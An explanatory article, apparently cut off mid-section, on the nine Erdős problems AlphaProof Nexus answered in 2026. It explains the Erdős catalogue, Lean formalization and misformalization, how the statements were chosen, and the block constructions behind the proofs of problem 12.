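# The nine Erdős problems solved by AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026

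## What are the Erdős problems, and what must a reader know to follow these nine?

The Erdős problems are mathematical questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed, or repeated from others, over a career of about 1,500 papers. Most of them concern whole numbers, networks or sets of points, and many take only a line or two to state. Since 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them in an online catalogue, erdosproblems.com, which now holds more than 1,200. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reported that AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had answered nine of the 353 open questions it tried from the catalogue. A computer checked every step of the nine proofs.

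### Erdős and the catalogue

For most of his adult life Erdős had no settled home. He travelled from host to host with a suitcase, wrote papers with more than 500 collaborators and posed problems wherever he went. He often offered a prize of his own money for a solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought hard or important. *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, an older online collection of 170 of his questions about networks, attributes much of his legacy to his ability to see a deep issue in a problem that looks simple.

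Not all Erdős problems are deep. Some became central to whole subfields, while others attracted little attention and took only modest effort to solve once somebody looked. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the problems vary more than their shared name suggests. A reader who hears that someone has solved "an Erdős problem" therefore learns very little about how hard it was.

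Bloom began the catalogue for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals and amateurs grew around it. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, used the catalogue's database to count 1,221 problems as of 17 October 2026, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved. An entry such as Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143* gives the statement, its status, references to partial results and a note on whether a version in computer code exists. Readers can also mark a problem as difficult or tractable.

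Bloom often rewords Erdős's problems in the catalogue to make them shorter or clearer. One number can cover several questions, either because Erdős asked them together or because the commentary mentions a related question, called a variant. A problem is labelled "open" if nobody has reported a solution to the catalogue, so Bloom warns readers to search the literature before they trust the label. For example, on Christmas morning 2025 a student, Kevin Barreto, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, and within hours another reader pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Whether a problem counts as "solved" can also be a matter of judgement. On the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Bloom gave the example of a proof that covers all large integers but leaves a finite computation undone.

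### Stating a problem in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which statements and proofs are code. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and mathematicians have since built a large shared library for it, Mathlib, which contains the standard definitions and many known theorems. Here is a small statement in Lean, that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_odds (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
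    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers and the assumptions that both are odd. The claim comes next, and the proof belongs after `by`. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts a file that contains it but does not count the theorem as proved. Here the line `exact ha.add_odd hb` would complete the proof by using a fact already in Mathlib. A research-level proof may need thousands of such lines. Lean checks them one at a time and keeps a list of what remains to be shown. The proof is complete when the list is empty and no `sorry` remains. For a yes-or-no question, the file can also leave the answer blank, so that a solver must choose true or false and then prove that choice.

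Lean's kernel, the small core of the program that verifies each inference, makes the final check. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts a solution as correct only if the kernel accepts it with no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A checker also has to block cheating. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list several tricks, including proving a theorem that merely resembles the target and redefining a term so that the target becomes trivial. Their own checker compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and then replays the whole proof through the kernel. One still has to trust the software itself. Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely contains bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

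A proof that Lean accepts is about as certain as mathematics gets, but it proves only the statement in the file. Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the statement is the one Erdős had in mind, or that it is important. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

Mathematicians who work with Lean call a formal statement that misses its intended meaning a misformalization. Such mistakes are easy to overlook. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is a sum of two primes". A person reads past the slip, but a computer can refute the statement at once, because 2 is even and is not a sum of two primes. Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

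The 353 statements came from Formal Conjectures, the collection described in the 2026 paper of that name. It consists of problems stated in Lean, mostly without proofs. Google DeepMind released it in May 2025 as an open-source project that outside mathematicians contribute to, and it has grown to 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open research questions. Human reviewers examine each contribution, and AI provers regularly attempt the problems, partly because a suspiciously easy proof tends to expose a faulty statement. By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. An audit of 100 statements from the collection's solved and supporting material found 14 that were unfaithful to their source, though only three of these made the claim weaker than intended. The risk of proving something weaker than the intended claim is therefore low but not negligible, so someone who knows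 the subject still has to read the statement, even if nobody has to check the proof.

The figure of 353 counts Lean statements rather than problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that it includes separate parts of a single problem and variants of differing strength. It covers only what volunteers had translated into Lean by then, and the statements were not selected for importance.

### Sumsets and density

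The nine questions belong to four related fields. Additive number theory studies which numbers are sums of members of given sets. The study of divisibility includes questions such as how large a set can be if no member divides another, as in {4, 6, 9}. Ramsey theory studies patterns that every arrangement must contain. For example, any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Combinatorial geometry studies patterns in sets of points, such as how many can lie on a common line.

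Much of the additive work starts from the sumset. For two sets A and B, the sumset A + B contains every sum a + b with a from A and b from B. If A = {1, 2, 5} and B = {0, 10}, then A + B = {1, 2, 5, 11, 12, 15}. A set can also be added to itself, and a number may then pair with itself, so A + A = {2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10}. Three numbers can produce at most six sums, and {1, 2, 5} reaches that maximum. The set {1, 2, 3} produces only five, because 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 are equal.

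A set of k numbers gives at most k(k + 1)/2 different sums, roughly half of k². This is why the sizes of sets are so often compared with √N. For example, if A + A is to contain half of the numbers up to a million, A needs at least 1,000 members in that range, and 1,000 is the square root of a million.

The size of an infinite set A of positive integers is usually measured by its density rather than by its number of members. If A(N) is the number of members of A among 1, 2, ..., N, then A(N)/N is the share of those numbers that belong to A. If this share approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the natural density of A. The odd numbers have natural density 1/2 and the multiples of 7 have 1/7. The squares have density 0, since they make up 1% of the numbers up to ten thousand and 0.1% up to a million, and their share keeps shrinking towards 0.

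The share does not always approach a single value. One example is the set of whole numbers with an odd number of digits: 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999, and so on.

| N | Members up to N | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 99 | 9 | 9.1% |
| 999 | 909 | 91.0% |
| 9,999 | 909 | 9.1% |
| 99,999 | 90,909 | 90.9% |

The share keeps moving between values near 10/11 and values near 1/11. These are the set's upper density and lower density, the largest and smallest limiting values of A(N)/N (lim sup and lim inf). A natural density exists exactly when the two are equal. They can be further apart if the intervals grow faster. Suppose a set includes the numbers up to 10, excludes those from there up to 1,000, includes those up to a million, excludes those up to ten billion, and continues with ever larger ratios. Each new interval contains a share of all the numbers so far that approaches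 1, so the upper density is 1 and the lower density is 0, the widest possible gap.

A set has positive upper density if the share exceeds some fixed positive level at infinitely many values of N, even if it collapses in between. Positive lower density is a stricter condition, because the share must stay above such a level from some point onwards. A question that says only "density" can therefore have different answers under different readings, and a Lean file has to pick one reading. The literature is also inconsistent. In 1946 Erdős and Niven, in *The α+β Hypothesis and Related Problems*, used "asymptotic density" for the lower limit, whereas *On the density of sumsets and product sets* (2019) reserves the phrase for the case where both limits coincide.

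It is hard to guess from a set's density how dense the sums of its elements will be. The even numbers have density 1/2, and so does their sumset, since the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers that leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4 also have density 1/2, but their sumset consists of the numbers with remainder 0, 1 or 2, which have density 3/4. There are about √N squares up to N, enough that the sums of two squares could have positive density, but those sums have density 0. Sums of up to three squares have density 5/6, as Erdős and Niven record.

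### Progressions and remainders

An arithmetic progression is a sequence of numbers with equal steps, such as 5, 8, 11. Three numbers x, y, z in increasing order form one exactly when x + z = 2y. A set with no three such members is progression-free. One example is {1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14}; adding 3 would create the progression 1, 2, 3. Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured in 1936 that a set of positive density must contain progressions of every finite length, and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975. An infinite progression-free set therefore has density 0. Such a set can still be useful because avoiding solutions to x + z = 2y leaves fewer coincidences among the sums of its members.

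The basic tool for questions about divisibility is the remainder. If two numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, their sum leaves remainder 2, so no multiple of 3 can divide that sum. Fixing remainders in advance can thus rule out a whole class of divisors without checking the numbers one by one.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that, if we choose a remainder for each of several divisors, some number leaves all of those remainders, as long as no two of the divisors share a factor greater than 1. For example, 10 is a multiple of 5 and leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, as do 25, 40 and every further number in steps of 15. If two divisors do share a factor, there may be no solution. No number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and remainder 0 on division by 6, because it would have to be both odd and even.

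Suppose we want three consecutive numbers divisible by 3, 5 and 7 in that order. We need a number n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 5 and n + 2 by 7. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a solution below 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which is n = 54, followed by 55 and 56. More divisors let us impose more conditions, but the smallest solution can become much larger. With conditions on the first ten primes, it may be in the billions. This hardly matters when the task is to show that an infinite set with some property exists, because we can always choose larger numbers.

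### Building an infinite set in blocks

That room makes a block construction work, which builds an infinite set from finite blocks, each placed far beyond the previous one. With the blocks {10, 11} and {1000, 1001, 1002}, sums within the first block lie between 20 and 22, sums across the two blocks between 1010 and 1013, and sums within the second between 2000 and 2004. These ranges don't overlap, so one can check each separately. If the second block were {12, 13, 14}, the ranges would overlap, and 24 would arise as 10 + 14, 11 + 13 and 12 + 12.

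Building the blocks in order also helps. The earlier blocks form a finite list of known numbers, so they impose only finitely many conditions on a new block. If these conditions concern remainders, the Chinese remainder theorem can often supply a starting point that meets them all, which can be enormous without causing problems. Later blocks are also unlikely to spoil earlier ones, because a positive integer never divides a smaller positive integer. A new member that exceeds every sum of two old members therefore cannot divide any of those sums.

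Wide spacing between blocks reduces the set's density. Suppose a block contains every integer from P to 1.1P and the next block starts at 1000P. At the end of the first block, the set contains at least 1/11 of the integers up to that point, but just before the next block its share is only about a hundredth of a percent. If the ratios between blocks keep growing, the lower density is 0. A weaker requirement, such as keeping the count of members up to N above √N, is much easier to meet, because a block with M members is enough until N reaches M². If P is a million, the block has about 100,000 members, and the set can skip every integer from the end of the block to about ten billion before the count falls below √N.

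## Which nine questions were answered?

The nine answers come under seven problem numbers in Bloom's catalogue: 12, 26, 125, 138, 152, 741 and 846. Five answers are "yes" and four are "no". The table gives the year each question appeared in print and, in the last column, its status in May 2026, when Tsoukalas and colleagues released their results.

| Problem | Posed | Field | Question | Answer | Main question or variant | Still open under this number |
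|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | Divisibility | If no member of an infinite set divides the sum of two larger members, can the count of members up to N stay above a fixed multiple of √N? | Yes | Main, first of three parts | Whether the reciprocals of the members can add up to infinity |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | Divisibility | Is there one constant c > 0 such that, for every set of this kind, the count falls below N^(1−c) at infinitely many N? | No | Main, second of three parts | The same |
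| 26 | – | Divisibility | If the reciprocals of a set add up to infinity, can we always add some k to every member so that the multiples of the new numbers cover as close to 100% of the integers as we like? | No | Variant | Nothing; the main question already had an answer |
| 125 | 1996 | Additive number theory | Add every number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to every number with only those digits in base 4. Do the sums have positive lower density? | No | Main in the preprint, variant in the Lean collection | Whether the sums have positive upper density |
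| 138 | 1981 | Ramsey theory | Do the gaps between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit? | Yes | Variant | How fast the van der Waerden numbers themselves grow |
| 152 | 1994 | Additive number theory | Must large Sidon sets have many isolated sums? | Yes | Main | Nothing in the question as posed |
| 741(i) | 1994 | Additive number theory | If A + A has positive upper density, can we always split A into two parts whose sumsets both have positive upper density? | Yes | Main, first of two parts | Nothing in the question as posed |
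| 741(ii) | 1994 | Additive number theory | Is there a basis of order 2 that we cannot split into two parts whose sumsets both have bounded gaps? | Yes | Main, second of two parts | Nothing in the question as posed |
| 846 | 1992 | Combinatorial geometry | If every n points of an infinite set in the plane include at least εn with no three on a line, for some fixed ε > 0, is the whole set a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line? | No | Main | Nothing in the question as posed |

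The set {4, 6, 9} satisfies the condition in problem 12 because 4 does not divide 6 + 9. Adding 10 breaks the condition because 4 divides 6 + 10. Each new member creates sums that no member smaller than both terms may divide, and both questions ask how dense an infinite set can be under that restriction.

In problem 26, the requirement that the reciprocals add up to infinity allows the set of all whole numbers but excludes very thin sets, such as the squares. The question concerns the multiples of the set's members after each is shifted by k. A shift of k = 1, for example, turns 5 and 9 into 6 and 10. In problem 125, one of the sums is 10 + 17 = 27, because 10 is written 101 in base 3 and 17 is written 101 in base 4.

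A van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring of 1, 2, ..., N in two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. W(3) is 9 and W(4) is 35, so the gap is 26. Mathematicians know only a few of these numbers exactly, so nobody can settle the question by listing the gaps.

A Sidon set is a set in which all sums of two members are different, apart from the order of the terms. For example, {1, 2, 5} is a Sidon set, with sums 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10. A sum is isolated if neither of the integers next to it is also a sum. Here only 10 is isolated, because 9 and 11 are not sums. Problem 152 asks whether the number of isolated sums must exceed any given bound once the Sidon set is large enough.

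A basis of order 2 is a set, which may include 0, such that every natural number is a sum of two of its members. The even numbers together with 1 form such a basis, since every odd number is an even number plus 1. A set has bounded gaps if the distance between neighbouring members never exceeds some fixed length. The multiples of 7 have bounded gaps, but the squares do not.

The condition in problem 846 rules out a set whose points all lie on one line, because any subset with no three on a line has at most two points. The points of a circle satisfy the condition, since no line meets a circle more than twice. The hard cases are sets in which many lines pass through three or more points, but every finite subset still has a large subset with no three on a line.

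### Nine answers under seven numbers

Formal Conjectures has a separate theorem for each part of a problem. Problem 12 has three parts and problem 741 has two. The system answered nine questions in total: two from each of these problems and one from each of the other five.

In a 1970 paper, Erdős and András Sárközy posed the two questions that stood open for 56 years. They are the first two parts of problem 12, not two separate Erdős problems. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* correctly refers to them as two questions posed in 1970.

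These two answers are also not independent. The set that answers 12(ii) has at least N^(1−ε) members up to N, for any ε > 0 and all sufficiently large N. Taking ε = 1/4 gives at least N^(3/4) members, which is more than √N, so the same set answers 12(i). Tsoukalas and colleagues point this out, but they count both answers because the system received the two statements separately and found a proof of each.

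Only three whole problems in the catalogue, 152, 741 and 846, went from open to fully answered. The third question in Problem 12 remains open, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe it as seemingly difficult. In Problem 125, the sums have lower density 0, but it is still unknown whether their upper density is also 0, which would give them natural density 0, or positive, which would mean they have no natural density. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt also calls some of the solutions partial in *KI in der Mathematik*, a set of expert comments (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026).

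### Main questions and variants

Tsoukalas and colleagues mark two of the nine as variants, those under 138 and 26. The main problem under 138 is to find better bounds on W(k) itself. A proof that the gaps between these numbers grow without limit gives some information about their size, but it is compatible with quite slow growth, far below what mathematicians would like to prove.

The variant under 26 does not come from Erdős, which is why the table has no year for it. Its Lean file carries the name of the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum. Erdős asked whether some shift k always makes the multiples cover almost all integers (a set of density 1). Imre Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample. The variant requires only that the coverage can get as close to 100% as we like, with a different k for each level. A set could fail Erdős's version and still pass this one if suitable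 shifts gave 99%, 99.9% and so on without any of them reaching 100%. The system's counterexample fails even this weaker version, because its multiples cover less than three quarters of the integers for every k.

Problem 125 is harder to classify. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not mark it as a variant, but the name of its Lean file places the lower-density question among the variants. The classification depends on what "density" means in the original problem. Proving that the sums have lower density 0 settles whether they have positive natural density, but leaves open whether they have positive upper density. Two or three of the nine answers are therefore to variants, depending on whether 125 is counted as one.

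### How the 353 statements were chosen

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures contained in early February 2026, rather than picking promising problems from the catalogue.

Using only problems that volunteers had translated biases the selection towards those that are easy to state in Lean. A question about sets of whole numbers needs few definitions beyond those in Mathlib, but a contributor may have to define less common objects before stating a problem about them. Mathlib also helps a system find proofs. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof Nexus's successes were concentrated in areas where Mathlib is mature and where a task often splits into manageable steps. The missing problems may therefore be harder for the system than those it tried, in which case its success rate on the whole catalogue would be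 lower.

The system answered 9 of the 353 statements, a success rate of about 2.5% per statement rather than per problem.

Most announcements of mathematics done by AI do not include the information needed for this calculation. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who objected that companies announce successes and leave out failures. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether nine solutions came from ten attempts or ten thousand. Here the full list is known to contain 353 attempts, so the low success rate reflects careful reporting as well as the difficulty of the problems.

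The choice of problems can greatly change such a rate. In the same project, the system attempted conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. This time Tsoukalas and colleagues filtered the problems first. From 2,649 open conjectures, they had Gemini, Google's language model, select 500 that looked interesting, were not famous and seemed suitable for automated proof. Eight dropped out because of a Lean upgrade. The system proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%, compared with 2.5% of the Erdős problems. Part of the gap presumably comes from the filter, and part from the conjectures themselves, many of which had probably received little attention.

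For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom instead chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, based on their mathematical interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best of five AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, and the other four solved none. The benchmark deliberately left out the easier problems, so the similarity between this 3% and AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5% doesn't mean that the two systems are about equally strong.

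The rate also depends on chance and the budget. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agents' searches vary considerably from run to run, so a second pass over the same 353 statements might have produced a somewhat different list. A failure shows only that the system found no proof within its budget, not whether the conjecture is true.

The statement of 741(i) also changed. Its first Lean version required a natural density, and the system disproved it. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant positive upper density. The system proved the corrected version, which is the one in the table. Only this second result is included in the count of nine.

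### Publication and errors in the first version

The team had announced most of the results in the comment threads on Bloom's site before it posted the preprint on 21 May 2026. It posted a revised version on 8 June. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Science* in October and still contained nine Erdős results. Schmitt and colleagues published comments on the paper on 8 October.

The overview table in the first version of the preprint misstates two of the nine results. The table above follows the theorems in the supplement, which state the results correctly.

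In the overview's statement of 12(i), the count of members exceeds a multiple of √N "infinitely often". The theorem is stronger, since the count stays above such a multiple for all sufficiently large N. A set built in blocks can easily satisfy the first condition but fail the second in the long gaps between blocks, and much of the proof goes into preventing this.

The overview reverses the conclusion of 741(ii). The theorem says that there is a basis such that, however we divide it into two parts, at least one part's sumset has arbitrarily long gaps. The supplement's link to the Lean file for this result leads to the file for 12(ii) instead.

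## How were the two questions open for 56 years answered? (Problem 12)

Problem 12 concerns infinite sets of positive integers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. In *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers* (1970), Erdős and Sárközy called this "property P" and asked how large such a set can be.

AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer to 12(i) is yes: such a set can have more than a fixed positive multiple of √N members up to N for all large N. It proved that the answer to 12(ii) is no, because for every c > 0, some such set has at least N^(1−c) members up to N for all large N. Erdős and Sárközy had expected some fixed c > 0 to keep every such set below N^(1−c) members for infinitely many N. They also expected the reciprocals of the members always to have a finite sum, but that question, 12(iii), is still open.

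They had started from a stricter rule, that no member may divide the sum of any two others. That question reduced to an old problem about progression-free sets, so they weakened the rule to cover only sums of two larger members. This restriction makes half of the machinery in the 2026 proofs unnecessary.

### What mathematicians knew before 2026

The main theorem of the 1970 paper is that every infinite set with property P has density 0. The proof counts the remainders that members can have. Suppose 7 is a member. The nonzero remainders on division by 7 form three pairs that add up to 7: 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. The larger members can use only one remainder from each pair, since 7 would otherwise divide a sum such as 8 + 13. At most one larger member can be a multiple of 7, so the rest have at most three of the seven possible remainders among them.

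If 11 is also a member, they have at most five of the eleven remainders on division by 11. By the Chinese remainder theorem, that leaves at most 15 of the 77 remainders on division by 77, or about 19%. Every further member that shares no factor with the earlier ones roughly halves the share again. Erdős and Sárközy showed that a set with positive upper density would contain as many such members as one likes, once a suitable common factor is divided out. Its share would then fall below every positive level, contradicting its positive upper density.

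A set of density 0 can still be nearly dense at some values of N. To show this, Erdős and Sárközy built a set in blocks. They took a fast-growing sequence y₁, y₂, y₃, ... and put into block i the integers between yᵢ and 1.5yᵢ that leave remainder 1 on division by (2yᵢ₋₁)!, the product of all integers up to 2yᵢ₋₁. Every member a of an earlier block divides this factorial, so every member of a later block leaves remainder 1 on division by a. The sum of two such later members leaves remainder 2, so a does not divide it. If one of the two terms comes from a's own block, the sum has the same remainder on division by a as a number strictly between a and 2a, so a does not divide it either.

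If yᵢ is large enough, dividing by even a huge factorial barely reduces the block's density. For any function f that tends to infinity, however slowly, large enough yᵢ therefore give the set more than N/f(N) members up to N for infinitely many N.

The drawback is the long gap before each block. Suppose one block is {11, 12, 13, 14}, with y = 10. The next member must leave remainder 1 on division by 20!, so it is at least 20! + 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Just before that point, the set has only four members, while √N is more than a billion. Questions 12(i) and 12(ii) are about these low points, so this construction answers neither.

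Erdős and Sárközy's example of a set without long gaps consists of the squares of the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (9, 49, 121, 361, 529 and so on). The set obeys the rule because none of these primes can divide the sum of two squares that are not multiples of that prime. For example, a square that is not a multiple of 7 leaves remainder 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and no two of these remainders (equal or not) add up to 7. So 7 cannot divide the sum of two such squares, and neither can 49. The argument fails for 5, because squares can leave remainders 1 and 4 when divided by 5, and these add up to 5.

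In general, let p be a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and suppose p divides q² + r², where q and r are larger primes. Since p does not divide q, we can divide by q modulo p, so x = r/q satisfies x² ≡ −1 modulo p. We then raise both sides to the power (p − 1)/2. The left side becomes x^(p−1), which is 1 modulo p by Fermat's little theorem. The right side remains −1 because the exponent is odd. This gives 1 ≡ −1 modulo p, which is impossible because p is odd.

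The number of these squares up to N is about √N/log N. There are 87 up to a million, where √N is 1,000. Erdős and Sárközy wrote, "We have not been able to do better". Erdős asked for an improvement several times in later years. One of his questions was whether the n-th member could be smaller than n², which would put about √N members below N.

Elsholtz and Planitzer came close in *On Erdős and Sárközy's sequences with Property P* (2016). They replaced the squares of primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 with the squares of products of such primes. If a² divides b² + c², then every prime factor of a of this kind must divide both b and c. So if a, b and c are each a product of k different primes of this kind, a² can divide b² + c² only if a, b and c are equal. For example, 21² does not divide 33² + 77², because 7 divides 21 but not 33.

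A fixed k gives only a modest gain, because larger numbers typically have more prime factors. Elsholtz and Planitzer therefore combined the sets for every k. To keep members of different sets from interfering, they multiplied all members of the k-th set by the fourth power of a prime reserved for that set, which they called an indicator. Their combined set has at least a constant multiple of

√N / (√(log N) · (log log N)² · (log log log N)²)

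members up to N. This falls short of √N only by a slowly growing factor. But there are only √N squares up to N, so a set of squares could at best settle 12(i) and could not refute 12(ii) for small values of c.

Other mathematicians tried instead to prove that such sets must be thin. Tomasz Schoen proved in 2001 that 12(ii) has a positive answer for sets in which no two members share a factor greater than 1, according to Baier's *A note on P-sets* (2004). Such a set has fewer than 2N^(2/3) members up to N for infinitely many N. Baier lowered the bound to (3 + ε)N^(2/3)/log N for any ε > 0. Both proofs use the same loss of remainders as the 1970 theorem and combine the conditions with a sieve. A set that refutes 12(ii) must therefore contain members with common factors, and in both of the 2026 constructions all members of a block share a prime factor.

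Later sources misstate these two results. Elsholtz and Planitzer quote the bounds without the words "for infinitely many N", and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12*, the documentation page for the Lean file, states them for all large N. They are false in that form. If we keep only the primes in the 1970 block construction, no two members share a factor, but the count still exceeds any multiple of N^(2/3) at the ends of suitably large blocks. The error does not affect the two answers, since neither proof uses these bounds.

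### The proof of 12(i)

The proof that Tsoukalas and colleagues translated back from Lean again builds the set in blocks, but with much smaller gaps. It combines a progression-free set with a system of prescribed remainders.

The progression-free set comes from a map f, defined by writing a number in base 2 and reading the digits in base 3. For example, 5 is 101 in base 2, and 101 in base 3 is 9 + 1 = 10, so f(5) = 10. For the numbers from 0 to 7, the map gives 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12 and 13.

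No three of these values form an arithmetic progression. If x + z = 2y, where x, y and z have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, then 2y has only the digits 0 and 2. Adding x and z never causes a carry, so a position where one has 0 and the other has 1 would produce the digit 1 in the sum. No such position can exist, so x and z are equal.

Each block also has its own odd prime, called its label. The first block's label is 3, the second's is 5, the third's is 7, and so on. Every member of a block is a multiple of that block's label and leaves remainder 1 when divided by each earlier label. For example, every member of the second block is a multiple of 5 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, which is equivalent to leaving remainder 10 when divided by 15. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that such a remainder exists for every block.

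For example, one small block consists of the numbers 120 + 3v, where v is 0, 1, 3 or 4. Another consists of the numbers 2,110 + 15v, where v is any of the eight values listed above.

| Block | Label | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 120, 123, 129, 132 |
| 2 | 5 | 2110, 2125, 2155, 2170, 2245, 2260, 2290, 2305 |

If a = 123, the two larger members could come from different blocks, such as 129 and 2,110. Since 129 is a multiple of 3 and 2,110 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, their sum, 2,239, also leaves remainder 1. It is therefore not a multiple of 3, so 123, which is a multiple of 3, cannot divide it. If both larger members come from the second block, such as 2,110 and 2,125, their sum leaves remainder 2, and 123 still cannot divide it. The same argument works for any number of blocks. If a has the label F and at least one of b and c lies in a later block, then b + c leaves remainder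 1 or 2 on division by F. Since F is at least 3, it does not divide b + c, and neither does a, which is a multiple of F.

If a, b and c all lie in the same block, the remainders do not help, because all three are multiples of F, so the proof uses the block's narrowness instead. Each block lies between some number P and 1.1P, so b + c is between 2P and 2.2P, and the quotient (b + c)/a is between 1.8 and 2.2. If the quotient is a whole number, it must be 2, so b + c = 2a. That would make b, a, c an arithmetic progression, but the values of f contain none.

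The count must still stay above a multiple of √N. The toy blocks don't achieve this, because just before 2,110 the set has four members and √N is about 46. To prevent such a drop, block i must have about √Pᵢ₊₁ members, where Pᵢ₊₁ is the start of the next block, and they must all fit between Pᵢ and 1.1Pᵢ.

The next block therefore cannot start too far away. The proof uses a scale of 3^((i+20)³) for block i, multiplied by 10 and by the product of the labels up to that block, which is tiny in comparison. With cubes in the exponent, P₂ is only about P₁ to the power 1.15, because 22³/21³ ≈ 1.15, and this power approaches 1 for later blocks. Block 1 thus needs about P₁^0.575 members. The map f provides more than that, because it has 2^k values below 3^k and so roughly Y^0.63 values up to a large number Y. The shift by 20 gives even the first block enough room, but it also makes the smallest member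 of the set thousands of digits long.

If N lies between two blocks, the last complete block alone has about √Pᵢ₊₁ members, which is at least about √N. If N lies inside block i, the previous block still has about √Pᵢ members, which is about 0.95√N or more because N is at most 1.1Pᵢ. Tsoukalas and colleagues use the simpler bound √N/√2. Either bound answers the question, which asks only for some positive multiple of √N.

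### Behrend's spheres and the proof of 12(ii)

The map f is not enough to refute 12(ii) for every c, because it takes only about Y^0.63 values up to Y. AlphaProof Nexus instead used a denser progression-free set that Felix Behrend constructed in 1946.

Behrend's idea is to use a fact about spheres to build a set of integers with no three in arithmetic progression. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so the midpoint of two distinct points on a sphere never lies on the sphere. Suppose we could encode the points of a sphere as integers so that adding integers corresponds to adding points. Then no three of these integers could be in arithmetic progression, because they would correspond to two points and their midpoint, all on the same sphere.

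A circle shows how this works in two dimensions. The points (8, 1), (7, 4), (4, 7) and (1, 8) all satisfy x² + y² = 65. Each pair can be read as a two-digit number in base 17, with x as the units digit, so (8, 1) becomes 8 + 17 = 25. The four points become 25, 75, 123 and 137, and no three of these form an arithmetic progression. Adding the numbers is the same as adding the points because no digit exceeds 8, so two digits add up to at most 16 and never cause a carry in base 17.

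The general version takes all vectors with D coordinates, each a whole number between 1 and m, and reads them as numbers in base 2m + 1. There are m^D such vectors. The sum of the squares of the coordinates is a whole number between 1 and Dm², so the vectors lie on at most Dm² different spheres. At least one sphere therefore contains at least m^D/(Dm²) of the vectors.

All of these numbers are below (2m + 1)^D. When D is large, dividing by Dm² hardly matters, and a sphere provides roughly Y^s numbers up to Y, where s = log m/log(2m + 1). For m = 10, s is about 0.76, for m = 1,000 about 0.91, and for m = 1,000,000 about 0.95. Increasing m brings s as close to 1 as we like, because log(2m + 1) exceeds log m by only about log 2, which becomes negligible relative to log m.

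The rest of the proof resembles that of 12(i). The blocks have labels and prescribed remainders, and each vector gets an extra leading digit m, so members of the same block differ by a factor of at most (m + 1)/m, which is never more than 1.5. Block k uses vectors with (k + 10)⁴ − 1 coordinates. Fourth powers, like cubes, grow slowly enough that the logarithm of each block's starting point is only slightly larger than the previous block's, so the gaps have little effect.

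For a given c, the proof uses an m large enough that s exceeds 1 − c/2. For c = 1/2, m = 10 is enough, but for c = 1/10, m has to exceed half a million. Since s is then more than c/2 above 1 − c, the difference covers the losses from the gaps, the labels and the choice of a sphere. The resulting set has at least N^(1−c) members up to N for all large N, so this c does not work in 12(ii). The argument applies to every c, so no constant works.

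The proof printed in the supplement establishes slightly less than the theorem states. Under the theorem, a single set has at least N^(1−ε) members for every ε > 0 once N is large enough. But the proof fixes c first and then chooses m, so it produces a different set for each c. This is enough for 12(ii), because refuting "some c works for all sets" requires only one counterexample for each c. A single set with the stronger property also exists, as the construction below shows.

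The set for c = 1/2 also settles 12(i). AlphaProof Nexus found several proofs of 12(ii), and Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote up the first, which happened to differ most from the proof of 12(i).

### A shorter proof of both answers

Both proofs use progression-free sets to exclude the case b + c = 2a. This case cannot occur even if the block contains progressions, because b and c are both larger than a, so b + c is larger than 2a.

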